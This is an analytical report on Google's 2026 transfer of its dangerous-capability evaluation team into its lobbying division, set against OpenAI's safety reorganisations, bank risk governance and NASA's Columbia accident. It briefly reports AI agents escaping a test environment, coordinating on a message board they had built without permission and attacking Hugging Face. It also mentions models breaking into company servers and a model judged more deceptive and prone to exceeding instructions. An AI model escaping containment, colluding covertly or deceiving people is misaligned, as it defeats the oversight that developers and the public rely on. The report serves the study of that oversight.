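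Google used the word "inform" to describe the teams' safety work, which suggests that they advise the people who make decisions. This matches the limited authority that evaluators have under the Frontier Safety Framework. One verb in a press statement is weak evidence, but Google also did not offer the team any new power over releases to make up for leaving the laboratory.

Google may also have had a managerial reason that it did not give. Pichai wanted the laboratory to move faster, and transferring other functions elsewhere would leave Kavukcuoglu with less to manage besides research and Gemini. In that case, Google need not have intended to weaken the evaluators. It may simply have thought their work could be separated from building models, an assumption that some of them disputed.

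### What staff objected to

Members of the team told managers that the transfer would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Drecksler. The Journal also saw discussions on an internal message board. Blueprint for Free Speech, summarising the Journal's story, reports that staff feared for the independence of their research and their ability to detect threats. DIGITIMES reports internal concern that the team would become less able to identify risks in new models.

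Staff objected that they would see less of the developers' work, which they thought could prevent them from asking the right research questions. For example, if evaluators hear early that developers are teaching a model to plan laboratory experiments, they can design a test for that skill during training, but if they find out shortly before launch, they may have to use an older test that does not cover it. The results could then look reassuring only because the evaluators had not known in time to test for that skill.

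The published summaries define the concern about independence less clearly. Staff may have worried that policy executives would discourage tests likely to produce embarrassing results, or soften findings before publication. Neither Blueprint nor Drecksler reports an example of such interference, but the team had not yet moved, so the objections were predictions. The people who made them knew the work well but also had an interest in staying where they were.

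Some members asked to move to research groups that would stay in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. Google may simply have wanted to avoid sending global affairs a team too small to do its job. The requests show that at least some of the unhappy staff were willing to change jobs to stay near the models. After the refusals, they could accept the transfer or leave the company. Daily News mentions fears that people would leave, but does not say whether anyone had done so.

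It is hard to tell how widespread the opposition was. Blueprint writes that "some" of the 90 people were worried, but neither it nor Drecksler says how many complained or asked to stay. The message-board posts are useful evidence because employees wrote them at the time. But people who are content with a reorganisation have less reason to post about it, so the posts may make opposition look more common than it was. The summaries do not name any staff who objected or quote any team members who welcomed the move.

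The events of the previous months probably affected how staff received the news. Many had just learned from the press of their leader's departure, and some had seen a campaign against the Pentagon agreement fail. People in that position might distrust even a harmless reorganisation. Their practical concerns about access could still be valid, so these are best judged separately from the general mood.

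### Outside reactions

Few outsiders commented by name on the transfer itself. Blueprint for Free Speech published an article about it, which mostly retold the Journal's story. To explain why people were anxious about AI safety, the article cited recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into other companies' servers, and quoted OpenAI's description of one of them as a "warning shot". None of the incidents involved a Google model. The article did not recommend putting the team anywhere else.

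Drecksler put the staff's objections in his headline but added no opinion of his own. Google's statement is the only public defence of the transfer in these accounts. No named outside expert appears to have argued that global affairs was a good place for dangerous-capability evaluations, or to have set out a detailed case against it.

The leadership change drew far more comment, most of it about competition. Peter Liu, a former Google employee, predicted that more talented people would leave. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, suggested that Hassabis cared more about long-term research than about catching up in coding. Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer who had co-founded another AI company, said "it's so over" for Google. Mallaby, however, considered it logical for Hassabis to turn from science to AI's effects on society. These comments all came about three weeks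 before the team's transfer became public, and none addressed who should test Gemini for dangerous capabilities.

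## Whether the move weakens independent oversight

Staff objected to the transfer because they feared it would reduce their independence and make it harder to see what developers were doing. Because of how Google handles evaluations, the team could also lose influence over releases, and policy executives could filter what it publishes. These four concerns rest on different facts, so some may be valid even if others are not.

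### Softer findings

The first premise of the argument about lobbying, which few people would dispute, is that global affairs does well when governments treat Google favourably. The second is that a bad dangerous-capability result makes favourable treatment less likely. If Google is telling legislators that voluntary testing works, a finding that Gemini can help someone make a nerve agent is useful to anyone who wants stricter rules. The third is that executives in global affairs can influence the findings through the team's budget, its promotions and the choice of what to test. If all three are true, the findings will probably get milder over time, even if nobody tells an evaluator to change one.

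A published finding may embarrass Google's lobbyists, but a danger that the company has missed could hurt them much more. If a government laboratory or a criminal found it first, Walker's staff would have to explain why Google's own tests had not. Walker is also responsible for the compliance lawyers, so he has good reason to want bad news early, but less reason to want anyone else to hear it. The lawyers may also prefer that evaluators not put alarming findings in writing, because a court could later order Google to hand over the documents.

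Nobody outside Google can check whether global affairs influences the team's work, because the company has not said who sets the team's budget or decides on promotions. Any influence would also be hard to detect, because a report could be accurate and still reflect a biased choice of tests. For example, an evaluator with time for only five of eight possible tests might leave out the one that caused trouble last year.

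This argument gives more reason to worry about how Google will word and disclose results than about whether the team will look for dangers at all.

### Less access to the developers

Google accepted the main premise of the access argument in April 2024, when it said it was moving Responsible AI teams into the laboratory to bring them closer to the models. The argument also depends on the assumptions that evaluators learn a good deal informally, from meetings and conversations with developers, and that they will have fewer of these once they work for another organisation.

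Helen King has offered the best reply to the concern that the move weakens independent oversight. She said that the team's work would not change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to Google DeepMind, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (iXBT, 2026), a Russian news story based on an account in Quartz. A new reporting line also need not change where people sit or which documents they can open, and no published account of the transfer mentions anyone moving to another building or losing permissions.

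King's assurance of full access does not ensure that evaluators will know what to ask for. If developers mention a new tool only at a weekly meeting that the evaluators used to attend, the evaluators can't ask for it until someone tells them it exists. Accounts of the assurance also don't say how long the access will last or who would enforce it.

This is the best supported of the four arguments. Google has endorsed its main premise, and the harm could happen without anyone intending it.

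### Less authority over releases

The move can reduce the team's authority only if the team had some before. Its members had no known power to stop a release, but the Responsibility and Safety Council, which King co-chaired, may have had that power. WIRED reported in early 2024 that the council was responsible for ethical reviews of Google's most advanced models, including Gemini. Google has sometimes described the council as making release decisions and sometimes as only giving advice.

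The argument also holds only if King's seat depended on her job in the laboratory. This is plausible, since a council that belongs to Google DeepMind might not want a co-chair from another organisation. But Google could just as easily have kept her on because her team still does the testing. It has not said whether she remains co-chair.

Supporters of the move could reply that the team can now appeal more effectively. In August, a dispute between evaluators and Gemini's developers could have been settled by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was responsible for delivering Gemini. King's new superiors do not work for him, so if Walker supported her, Kavukcuoglu could not settle the dispute alone, and it would presumably go to Pichai.

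This route is valuable only if Walker is willing to use it. He needs the laboratory's cooperation on many other subjects and may not want to use up his influence on a disputed virology test. The Responsible Innovation team is also a discouraging precedent. It was in global affairs, according to OODA Loop's short news brief *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, and its reviewers failed to stop the launch of Bard.

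### Filtered publication

The argument about publication rests on three premises. The best supported is that outsiders learn about Gemini's evaluations mostly from what Google publishes, and usually see even external evaluators' findings only in Google's summaries. The other two are inferences: that policy executives will have a say in the text, and that they will remove what embarrasses the company. An organisation that lobbies on AI would very likely want to read its staff's papers on AI's dangers before they are published, though.

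According to iXBT, King said external publication would remain important and would have support. This assurance is weaker than it sounds because "support" could mean anything from money for conferences to a right to publish over an executive's objection.

A better reply is that the evaluators would not have been free to speak if they had stayed at Google DeepMind. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that the laboratory's London employees were frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* attributes the limits to non-disclosure agreements. Both articles date from November 2026 and concern people at the laboratory. However, the restrictions they describe apply to individuals and do not show who edits a model card.

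Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model helped with each stage of a biological attack would be useful to attackers. Readers who notice a gap therefore can't tell whether Google left something out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. But many details are harmless, such as how many experts tested the model, how many days they had and which version they used. If Google starts leaving out details like these, the risk of helping attackers will be a poor explanation.

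### What the team may gain

One argument for the transfer is that, at Google DeepMind, the team shared a boss with the people who wanted to release Gemini and were already behind schedule. As far as is publicly known, nobody above the team in global affairs has a Gemini launch date to meet.

The team now faces pressure from lobbying rather than from product launches. Each launch sets a deadline for deciding whether a result is serious. Lobbying usually works over months or years and has more to do with what the public hears, but it has deadlines too. For example, a CBRN warning would be very unwelcome in the week Walker was due to speak to a legislative committee.

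The move probably puts the team under less pressure to finish quickly and more pressure to disclose little. That trade-off could be worthwhile if the people who decide on releases are careful and well informed. It is a bad one if outsiders are the main check on those people, because outsiders need the information that global affairs has most reason to withhold.

Google's argument that the move brings its responsibility teams together also has some force. The same models run in many Google products, and a central group could turn one finding into a rule for all of them. For example, if researchers found that a chatbot's personal questions made lonely users more dependent on it, they could seek a change in several products at once. Bringing the teams together could also expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams had each left to the other.

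But Kavukcuoglu runs the Gemini app, the product that matters most for the psychological half of the team's work, and the transfer put the researchers in a different organisation from the people who build it. Pooling also means that several teams may ultimately report to the same executive. If he dismissed a finding, it would have fewer other ways to reach the people who decide.

### The three lines model

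Banks and airlines had to decide where to put their risk staff long before AI companies did. Many companies divide risk management into three lines of defence. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second offers expert help to the first, but also monitors and challenges it. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI companies. Schuett puts research leads and product managers in the first line, and risk management, legal and compliance teams in the second. For the third, he suggests that large technology companies add AI specialists to their existing internal audit teams.

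King's team does not fit neatly into any of the lines. It takes measurements that developers rely on to manage the risks of their own product, and it also challenges those developers. At Google DeepMind, it did both from inside the first line's organisation. In global affairs, it joins legal and compliance staff, so on paper it now looks more like a second line.

Critics of the three lines of defence model give some support to each side of the dispute over the transfer. Schuett summarises a complaint that second-line staff are often too close to the people making money and adopt their attitude to risk, which is a reason to move the evaluation team out of the laboratory. Critics also complain that these staff often lack the skills to challenge the first line, and may not notice that they see only what it "chooses to show them". Moving the team further from the laboratory could make those problems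 worse.

Schuett's advice fits neither arrangement well. He wrote that AI companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, which in practice seldom see themselves as responsible for managing risk. He preferred expanding the role of an existing risk management team, under a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. King's team could fit his advice if Google gave it a similar mandate and route to the board, but moving it into the same division as the lobbyists provides neither.

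In this model, the third line is the most independent because internal auditors report directly to the board, mainly to its audit committee. Most of the committee's members are not executives. These directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need someone inside the company who can tell them when that information is wrong. King's team cannot have this position in either the laboratory or global affairs, because both are part of management. Schuett noted that Alphabet had an internal audit function but thought that such teams at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. It is not publicly known whether Alphabet's auditors now examine Gemini's evaluations.

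In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisations followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduced risk. The nearest evidence was about internal audit alone and came from a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and perceived risk can fall while real risk does not.

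### Risk officers in banks

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators paid more attention to whether a bank's risk officer could stand up to its chief executive. The main international guidance is *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), from the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors. The guidance endorses the three lines, and the committee still lists it as current.

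According to *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank's chief risk officer should have "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board", and the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal.

Much of a bank risk officer's independence comes from the rule on dismissal. If she warns against a profitable set of property loans and the chief executive wants to replace her, he has to explain this to directors, who can ask for her side. He may still replace her, but he cannot do it quietly, and she knows this when she writes her warning. Pay also matters, because a risk officer whose bonus grew with lending would have a reason to approve the loans. The Basel Committee treats pay as one of the ways a bank shows its staff what risks are acceptable.

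By this standard, King's independence depends on who can remove her, cut her budget or reduce her bonus. If Kavukcuoglu used to have those powers and Walker has them now, she still depends on an executive. If Alphabet's board had to approve her dismissal, it would matter much less which of them she worked for. None of the reported assurances concerns dismissal or access to the board. There is no sign that she had such protection at Google DeepMind either, so she may not have lost any in the transfer.

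### NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The Columbia accident is the most useful comparison because NASA had already tried to make its safety staff independent.

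After the Challenger accident in 1986, a government commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office at its headquarters, but the head of the office did not get that authority, and safety staff around the agency still depended on the programmes for money. By 2003, programmes were buying safety services from NASA's centres, so the shuttle programme's budget affected how much safety review it received. Government auditors had pointed out the same problem in 1990.

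One safety manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, he ran a review for headquarters that assessed his own activities. King had a milder version of this conflict in the laboratory, where she led the evaluators and co-chaired a council that could review their findings. If she has left the council, the transfer has removed that conflict, but her team may have lost its best way to get a decision.

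NASA had problems besides money. During Columbia's flight, managers refused engineers' request for images of the damaged area. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without pictures that could have shown it. Other engineers emailed their worries to one another, but those emails never reached the managers running the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that these engineers were separated from the decision "by distance and rank". In meetings, people arguing against the safety staff almost always had more information and more capacity for analysis.

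Google's evaluators could face a similar burden of proof after a model crosses an alert threshold, when someone has to establish how close it is to the critical level. If developers are slow to provide a version of the model without safeguards, the evaluators may be unable to show that they need it.

NASA's experience also includes a reorganisation that went badly. Boeing, a shuttle contractor, moved its analysis of debris damage from Huntington Beach in California to Houston. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase risk until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. The debris was about 400 times larger than anything their software was designed for, and nobody asked the experienced team for help. None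 of Google's evaluators is known to have had to relocate, but some asked to stay in the laboratory. If many of them leave, the team could lose much of its skill even if it keeps its 90 posts.

For contrast, the Board examined three organisations that had managed dangerous technology well. Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, gave its director a term of at least eight years and encouraged staff to argue against the majority. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, was relatively immune to budget pressure, and its project managers could not relax a requirement without approval from the people in charge of it. The Aerospace Corporation checked rockets for the US Air Force and wrote a formal letter when one was ready to launch. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it faced no cost or schedule pressure.

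The Board reported that 2.9% of the Air Force's launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. It credited the corporation's checks with reducing engineering errors, although the two groups of launches may have differed in other ways, such as the rockets used. All three organisations combined technical skill with control over something the programme needed.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore wanted more than a separate safety office. It recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them, according to Spaceflight Now's account of the report. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. The Board also asked NASA to report its progress to Congress every year so that the reform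 would not fade as the earlier one had.

Google's closest equivalent to a margin is the gap between an alert threshold and a critical capability level. Google can set a new threshold after a model has crossed the old one, and it does not say who must agree. King's team would have real authority in either organisation if only it could raise a threshold. But if Gemini's managers can also do so, the team lacks what the Board considered most important, and may have lacked it at Google DeepMind too.

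The comparison is limited because NASA launched a few shuttles a year and could see when one had failed, whereas Google releases models frequently and may never learn that one of them helped an attacker. Good information before a release is therefore more important for Google.

### A worrying result two weeks before a launch

In a hypothetical case where the reporting line might matter, Google plans to release an invented model, Alder, on 15 March. On 1 March, two of eight red-teamers get usable help from Alder with a stage of a biological attack that earlier models had failed to help with. The table shows how the result would move up the reporting line as it was in August 2026 and after the transfer.

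| Step | In Google DeepMind | In global affairs | Not publicly known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers report the result | To King | To King | Whether they can also report it to anyone else |
| Testers ask for the final model without safeguards | A request within the laboratory | A request to another organisation, with King's assurance of access | How quickly developers must respond, and who settles a refusal |
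| Someone decides whether Alder has crossed the alert threshold | Probably people in the laboratory | Possibly the same people | Who decides, and who can change the threshold |
| King tells her superiors | Ultimately Kavukcuoglu | Ultimately Walker, in all likelihood | Her immediate boss in either organisation |
| The Responsibility and Safety Council considers the result | King co-chairs it | King may or may not still have a seat | Whether the council must meet, and whether it decides or advises |
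| The Launch Review forum considers the release | In the laboratory | Still in the laboratory, as far as is known | Who sits on it, and whether an objection postpones the launch |
| King appeals | To Kavukcuoglu, then perhaps Pichai | To Walker, then perhaps Pichai | Whether she can go to Alphabet's board |
| Google describes the result in the model card | Staff of the laboratory probably approve the text | Policy executives may also do so | Who has the last word |

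The gaps in the last column affect both lines, so the process was already unclear before the transfer. An outsider could not have said whether two successful red-teamers were enough to delay Alder.

King may be able to make a stronger appeal from global affairs, because her superiors there are not responsible for delivering Alder, but she may get the evidence for it later. Suppose repeating the tests takes five days, outside experts need another four to judge the answers, and the forum requires its papers two days in advance. That adds up to 11 days and leaves three to spare. The forum will have the findings when it meets if the developers provide the unprotected model at once, but not if the request takes four days to pass between organisations.

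The forum could then wait, or it could release Alder with extra safeguards and finish the assessment afterwards, as Google did with Deep Think. Walker's support would be most useful here. He could insist on a delay despite incomplete evidence, which would be harder for an executive responsible for Gemini's schedule. He might also ask for a gentler sentence in the model card.

A simple rule could remove most of this difference. If a CBRN alert automatically stopped the countdown until the evaluators had finished, slow access would delay the developers and give them a reason to hurry. The published framework contains no such rule.

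### Signs that would tell a harmful move from a harmless one

Most of the evidence that would settle whether the move weakens independent oversight is internal to Google, but some of it should become visible within about a year. Google's disclosures were already uneven before September 2026, so a change from that earlier pattern is better evidence than a single bad report.

- **Harmless details in the reports.** Google published the number of experts who tested Deep Think and the number of attempts its testers made on hacking challenges. If figures like these disappear while the discussion of safety benefits grows, someone is probably filtering the text. If Google adds the alert thresholds and the length of each test, the fear about publication looks mistaken.
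- **Tests that match new abilities.** When Google launches a model with a new tool or skill, its safety report should show that evaluators tested that skill. Repeated reliance on older tests would suggest that they had heard about it too late.
- **Dangers that others find first.** If outside testers often discover serious abilities that Google's evaluators missed, the team may have lost access or expertise. A single miss proves little, because any team can overlook something.
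- **A release that changes because of a finding.** If Google delays or restricts a model after a CBRN result and says so, the team still has influence. A year without such a case would be ambiguous, since the models might not have needed it.
- **Who leaves.** Steady staffing would support King's assurance about headcount, but experience matters more than the total. The departure of many senior biologists or chemists would be a bad sign even if Google filled every post.
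- **Unflattering research.** A study by the team showing that Gemini harmed some of its users would be strong evidence that global affairs tolerates bad news, especially if Google was arguing against regulation of chatbots at the time.
- **King's formal position.** Google could say whether she still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, whether she can take a dispute to Alphabet's board and who would have to approve her dismissal. None of this would give away anything useful to an attacker.

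## What followed when other companies moved or closed safety teams, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI is a useful comparison for Google because it has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff and tests its models for many of the same dangers. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it closed three teams. In July 2026, weeks before Google's transfer became public, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive and, according to the Financial Times, broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

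OpenAI's decision to put safety under research is the change most like Google's, because the teams kept their work and began reporting to a new boss. But it moved OpenAI's safety staff closer to the people who build its models, while Google moved its evaluators further away.

### The three teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

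OpenAI had pledged the computing power to a particular team, which no longer existed by the following year. Helen King's assurance that her team at Google will keep its computing resources has the same weakness, because it holds only while Google keeps the evaluators together as a team.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. Brundage wrote that he wanted more freedom and more time for problems that affect the whole AI industry, and that he planned to start or join a non-profit. He also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work, so his exit was less of a protest than Leike's.

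In both cases the leaders left before the closure or at the same time. Google also split up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, after the team's founder left. A company may close a team because nobody senior is left to run or defend it, so these cases don't show that reorganisations drive leaders away. But they suggest that King's departure would be a bad sign for her team.

OpenAI set up the third team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 and closed it in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved all seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

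Mission Alignment seems to have had a different purpose from Superalignment, although The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. According to Platformer, OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That is a broader and less technical task than research on controlling AI. The team's seven employees kept their jobs, but it is unclear whether anyone continued the work they had done together.

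There is no evidence that any of these three teams ran the tests OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Their closure is some indication of how long a safety team is likely to last, but little indication of what happens to dangerous-capability evaluations when the evaluators start reporting to someone new.

### Safety moves under research

OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation did affect its evaluators. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His work had covered both alignment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, working under Glaese, who was also head of alignment, according to Gizmodo.

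Chen wrote that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Google had made a similar argument in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web, critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent than a separate one and less able to delay or block a product.

OpenAI and Google moved their evaluators in opposite directions within about two months. Critics of both moves warned about the evaluators' independence, and both groups may be right. OpenAI's evaluators now answer to a research executive, and Google's to its lobbying organisation. Almost any executive who could manage such a team has some reason to dislike a bad result, so the objection about independence does not by itself show which arrangement is worse. The moves differ more clearly in the access they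 give evaluators. If Chen's plan works, OpenAI's evaluators will hear about new models sooner, whereas Google's staff expected to see less of the developers' work.

OpenAI lost several experienced people around the time of the change. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Bakalar had been at the company for less than a year. The article also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

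It is hard to say how many of these people left because of the new structure. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer were leaving in the same period. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of weak leaders, but didn't say whether this included the safety staff. In Heidecke's case, even the order of events is unclear, because The Next Web writes in one place that he left after the restructuring and in another that the restructuring followed his exit.

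### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team was the closest counterpart to the CBRN half of King's team. It assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

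A spokesperson then told Constantin that OpenAI had not disbanded the team. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both sides describe specialists who are each responsible for one subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had an overall view. Jain presumably has one, since all the specialists report to her, but she also runs the rest of safety systems.

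Earlier that summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Blueprint for Free Speech, summarising OpenAI's technical report, writes that 1,200 agents had built a message board, although OpenAI had not enabled them to communicate. Some found a way out and shared it there, and about 700 joined the attack. A specialist in cyber risk would recognise the break-in, but the unauthorised cooperation is a question for alignment researchers. If each judged only their own part of the episode, both could underestimate the danger.

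The attack happened before the team's reported break-up, so the break-up can't have caused it. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts the decision just days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That timing looks bad, but it could mean either that OpenAI weakened its oversight when it most needed it or that it had concluded the old arrangement had failed.

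Testing also seems to have become more rushed before any of the 2026 changes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its newly updated safety framework. A few days may be enough for automated tests, but that leaves little time for specialists to follow up a worrying answer and none for a trial with novices. Heidecke was head of safety systems at the time, and OpenAI had not yet put his teams under Glaese, so a dedicated safety organisation was not enough to protect testing time.

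OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* identifies who makes the decision more clearly than Google's framework, which refers only to an "appropriate governance function". At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The framework assigns none of these roles to the Preparedness team, so breaking up the team would not remove them.

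The process is still hard to follow, even with a named group. In April 2025, the spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months. She judged which safeguards were necessary. A former employee told the newsletter that it was hard to tell, even from inside, what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept its promises and who was working on them. Google's staff could have the same difficulty after the transfer, because the framework, the evaluators and the release decision now belong to different parts of the company.

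### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, about two months after its reorganisation, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The decision is the best evidence against the reorganisation's critics. Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more likely than earlier models to deceive people and to go beyond its instructions while pursuing a task.

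At OpenAI, safety staff who reported to a research executive produced a finding that stopped a major launch, and the head of safety systems publicly explained why. Critics of the new structure had predicted that she would have less leverage. The Astra decision shows that evaluators can influence a release without being separate from the people who build the model, but not that the new structure helped, because OpenAI might have made the same decision under the old one.

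OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. The Hugging Face attack was recent, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating it, though their subpoena concerned advertising, user data and internal policies. Jackson notes that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns and was calling for the industry to pace itself. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders already wanted to be cautious, which may have mattered more than Jain's place in the organisation.

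Evaluators who find a CBRN risk can expect less support from the commercial side of the company than those who find that a model deceives its users and ignores the limits of a task. Sales staff have their own reasons to want deception and overreach fixed, because they make the model a bad product. But a model that could help someone make a nerve agent may work perfectly for every paying customer. The Astra case is therefore weak evidence of how evaluators who find a CBRN risk would fare.

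Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same objection applies to Google wherever it puts King's team.

### How Google's transfer compares

| Team | Staff | Remit | Reporting line | Access or resources promised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment (OpenAI, May 2024) | Both leaders left; no figures for the rest | Team closed | New line not reported | 20% of computing power, pledged in 2023 |
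| AGI Readiness (OpenAI, October 2024) | Leader resigned; no figures for the rest | Team closed | New line not reported | None reported |
| Mission Alignment (OpenAI, February 2026) | All seven moved to other teams | Team closed | From Achiam to other teams' managers | None reported |
| Safety systems (OpenAI, July 2026) | Head left; no cuts reported | Kept, as far as is known | From Heidecke to Jain, under Glaese in research | Earlier role in model and launch decisions |
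| Preparedness (OpenAI, July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it) | No job losses apparent | Kept, but divided by subject | Subject leaders report to Jain | None reported |
| AI responsibility team (Google, September 2026) | About 90; King said headcount would not change | Kept, according to King | From Google DeepMind to global affairs | Computing resources and access to Google DeepMind |

On paper, Google treated its team better than OpenAI treated most of these teams. It kept the group together, and King's assurances went further than any OpenAI is known to have given the staff of the three closed teams. On the evidence from the time of the move, comparing the transfer to the end of Superalignment is therefore an exaggeration.

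However, none of the changes at OpenAI is known to have moved evaluators out of the organisation that builds the models. OpenAI's record therefore can't show whether Google's evaluators will learn too late what the developers are doing, which is the best supported worry about Google's move. It is better evidence about whether public promises protect safety teams. OpenAI publicly pledged a specific share of its computing power to Superalignment, but the team still did not last long.

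All five cases come from OpenAI, under largely the same leaders, so they are closer to one example than to five. They can't show how a larger and more profitable company, such as Microsoft or Meta, would treat its evaluators. OpenAI was also growing, competing and preparing to sell shares while it reorganised, and any of these could have shortened tests or driven people away even if it hadn't reorganised.

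News coverage probably makes reorganisations look worse than they are, because journalists are less likely to report on a safety team that changes managers and carries on as before. Early reports can also be one-sided. Constantin's article first appeared without comment from OpenAI, and she later acknowledged that she should have asked for one.

A fair test would compare similar models before and after a move, using figures such as how many days evaluators had and how many of their requests the developers refused. The closest figure from OpenAI is the cut in evaluators' time from months to days, but the Financial Times reported it more than a year before the company put safety under research. Comparable figures from after July 2026 would show whether Chen's plan gave evaluators more time.

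## Gemini's evaluations and incidents after the move, September to December 2026

In the ten weeks after the AI responsibility team joined global affairs, Google released two top-end models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's safety report on Argon is several times as long as the one on Gemini 3 Pro. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests in May. The intrusions happened at least three months before the transfer, so it can't have caused them. The transfer's effect on the Argon report is harder to judge, because much of the work on the report probably began while the team was still at Google DeepMind.

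### Two new models in four weeks

The first new model card in September, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, is dated 2 September in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list. That is about when the transfer took effect. Evaluators had probably done most of the testing before they changed organisations, so this card is better evidence about the old arrangement than the new one.

On 30 September, Google announced Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google first offered it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that these partners got it without its cyber guardrails, which limit its help with hacking. Google released it to everyone else on 13 October, the date of a second announcement,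 also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

Argon's model card has the same date, so the general public got the card and the model together. Partners had gained access 13 days earlier, which Google's framework can permit for trusted testers even before a full assessment. The dates don't show whether Google had finished assessing Argon by 30 September. Google had picked the early users and kept their number small, which limited the danger. But they had the version with the fewest protections, so safety depended on choosing the right partners and monitoring how they used it.

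The order of release suggests that Argon's hacking ability influenced the launch. Defenders who get a model first can find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Nearly eight months had passed since the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google was under pressure to catch up, but it accepted the delay. A dangerous-capability finding may have changed the release, but security or sales staff might have wanted the same order for their own reasons. The idea also predates the transfer, since Google had built a model for defenders in July.

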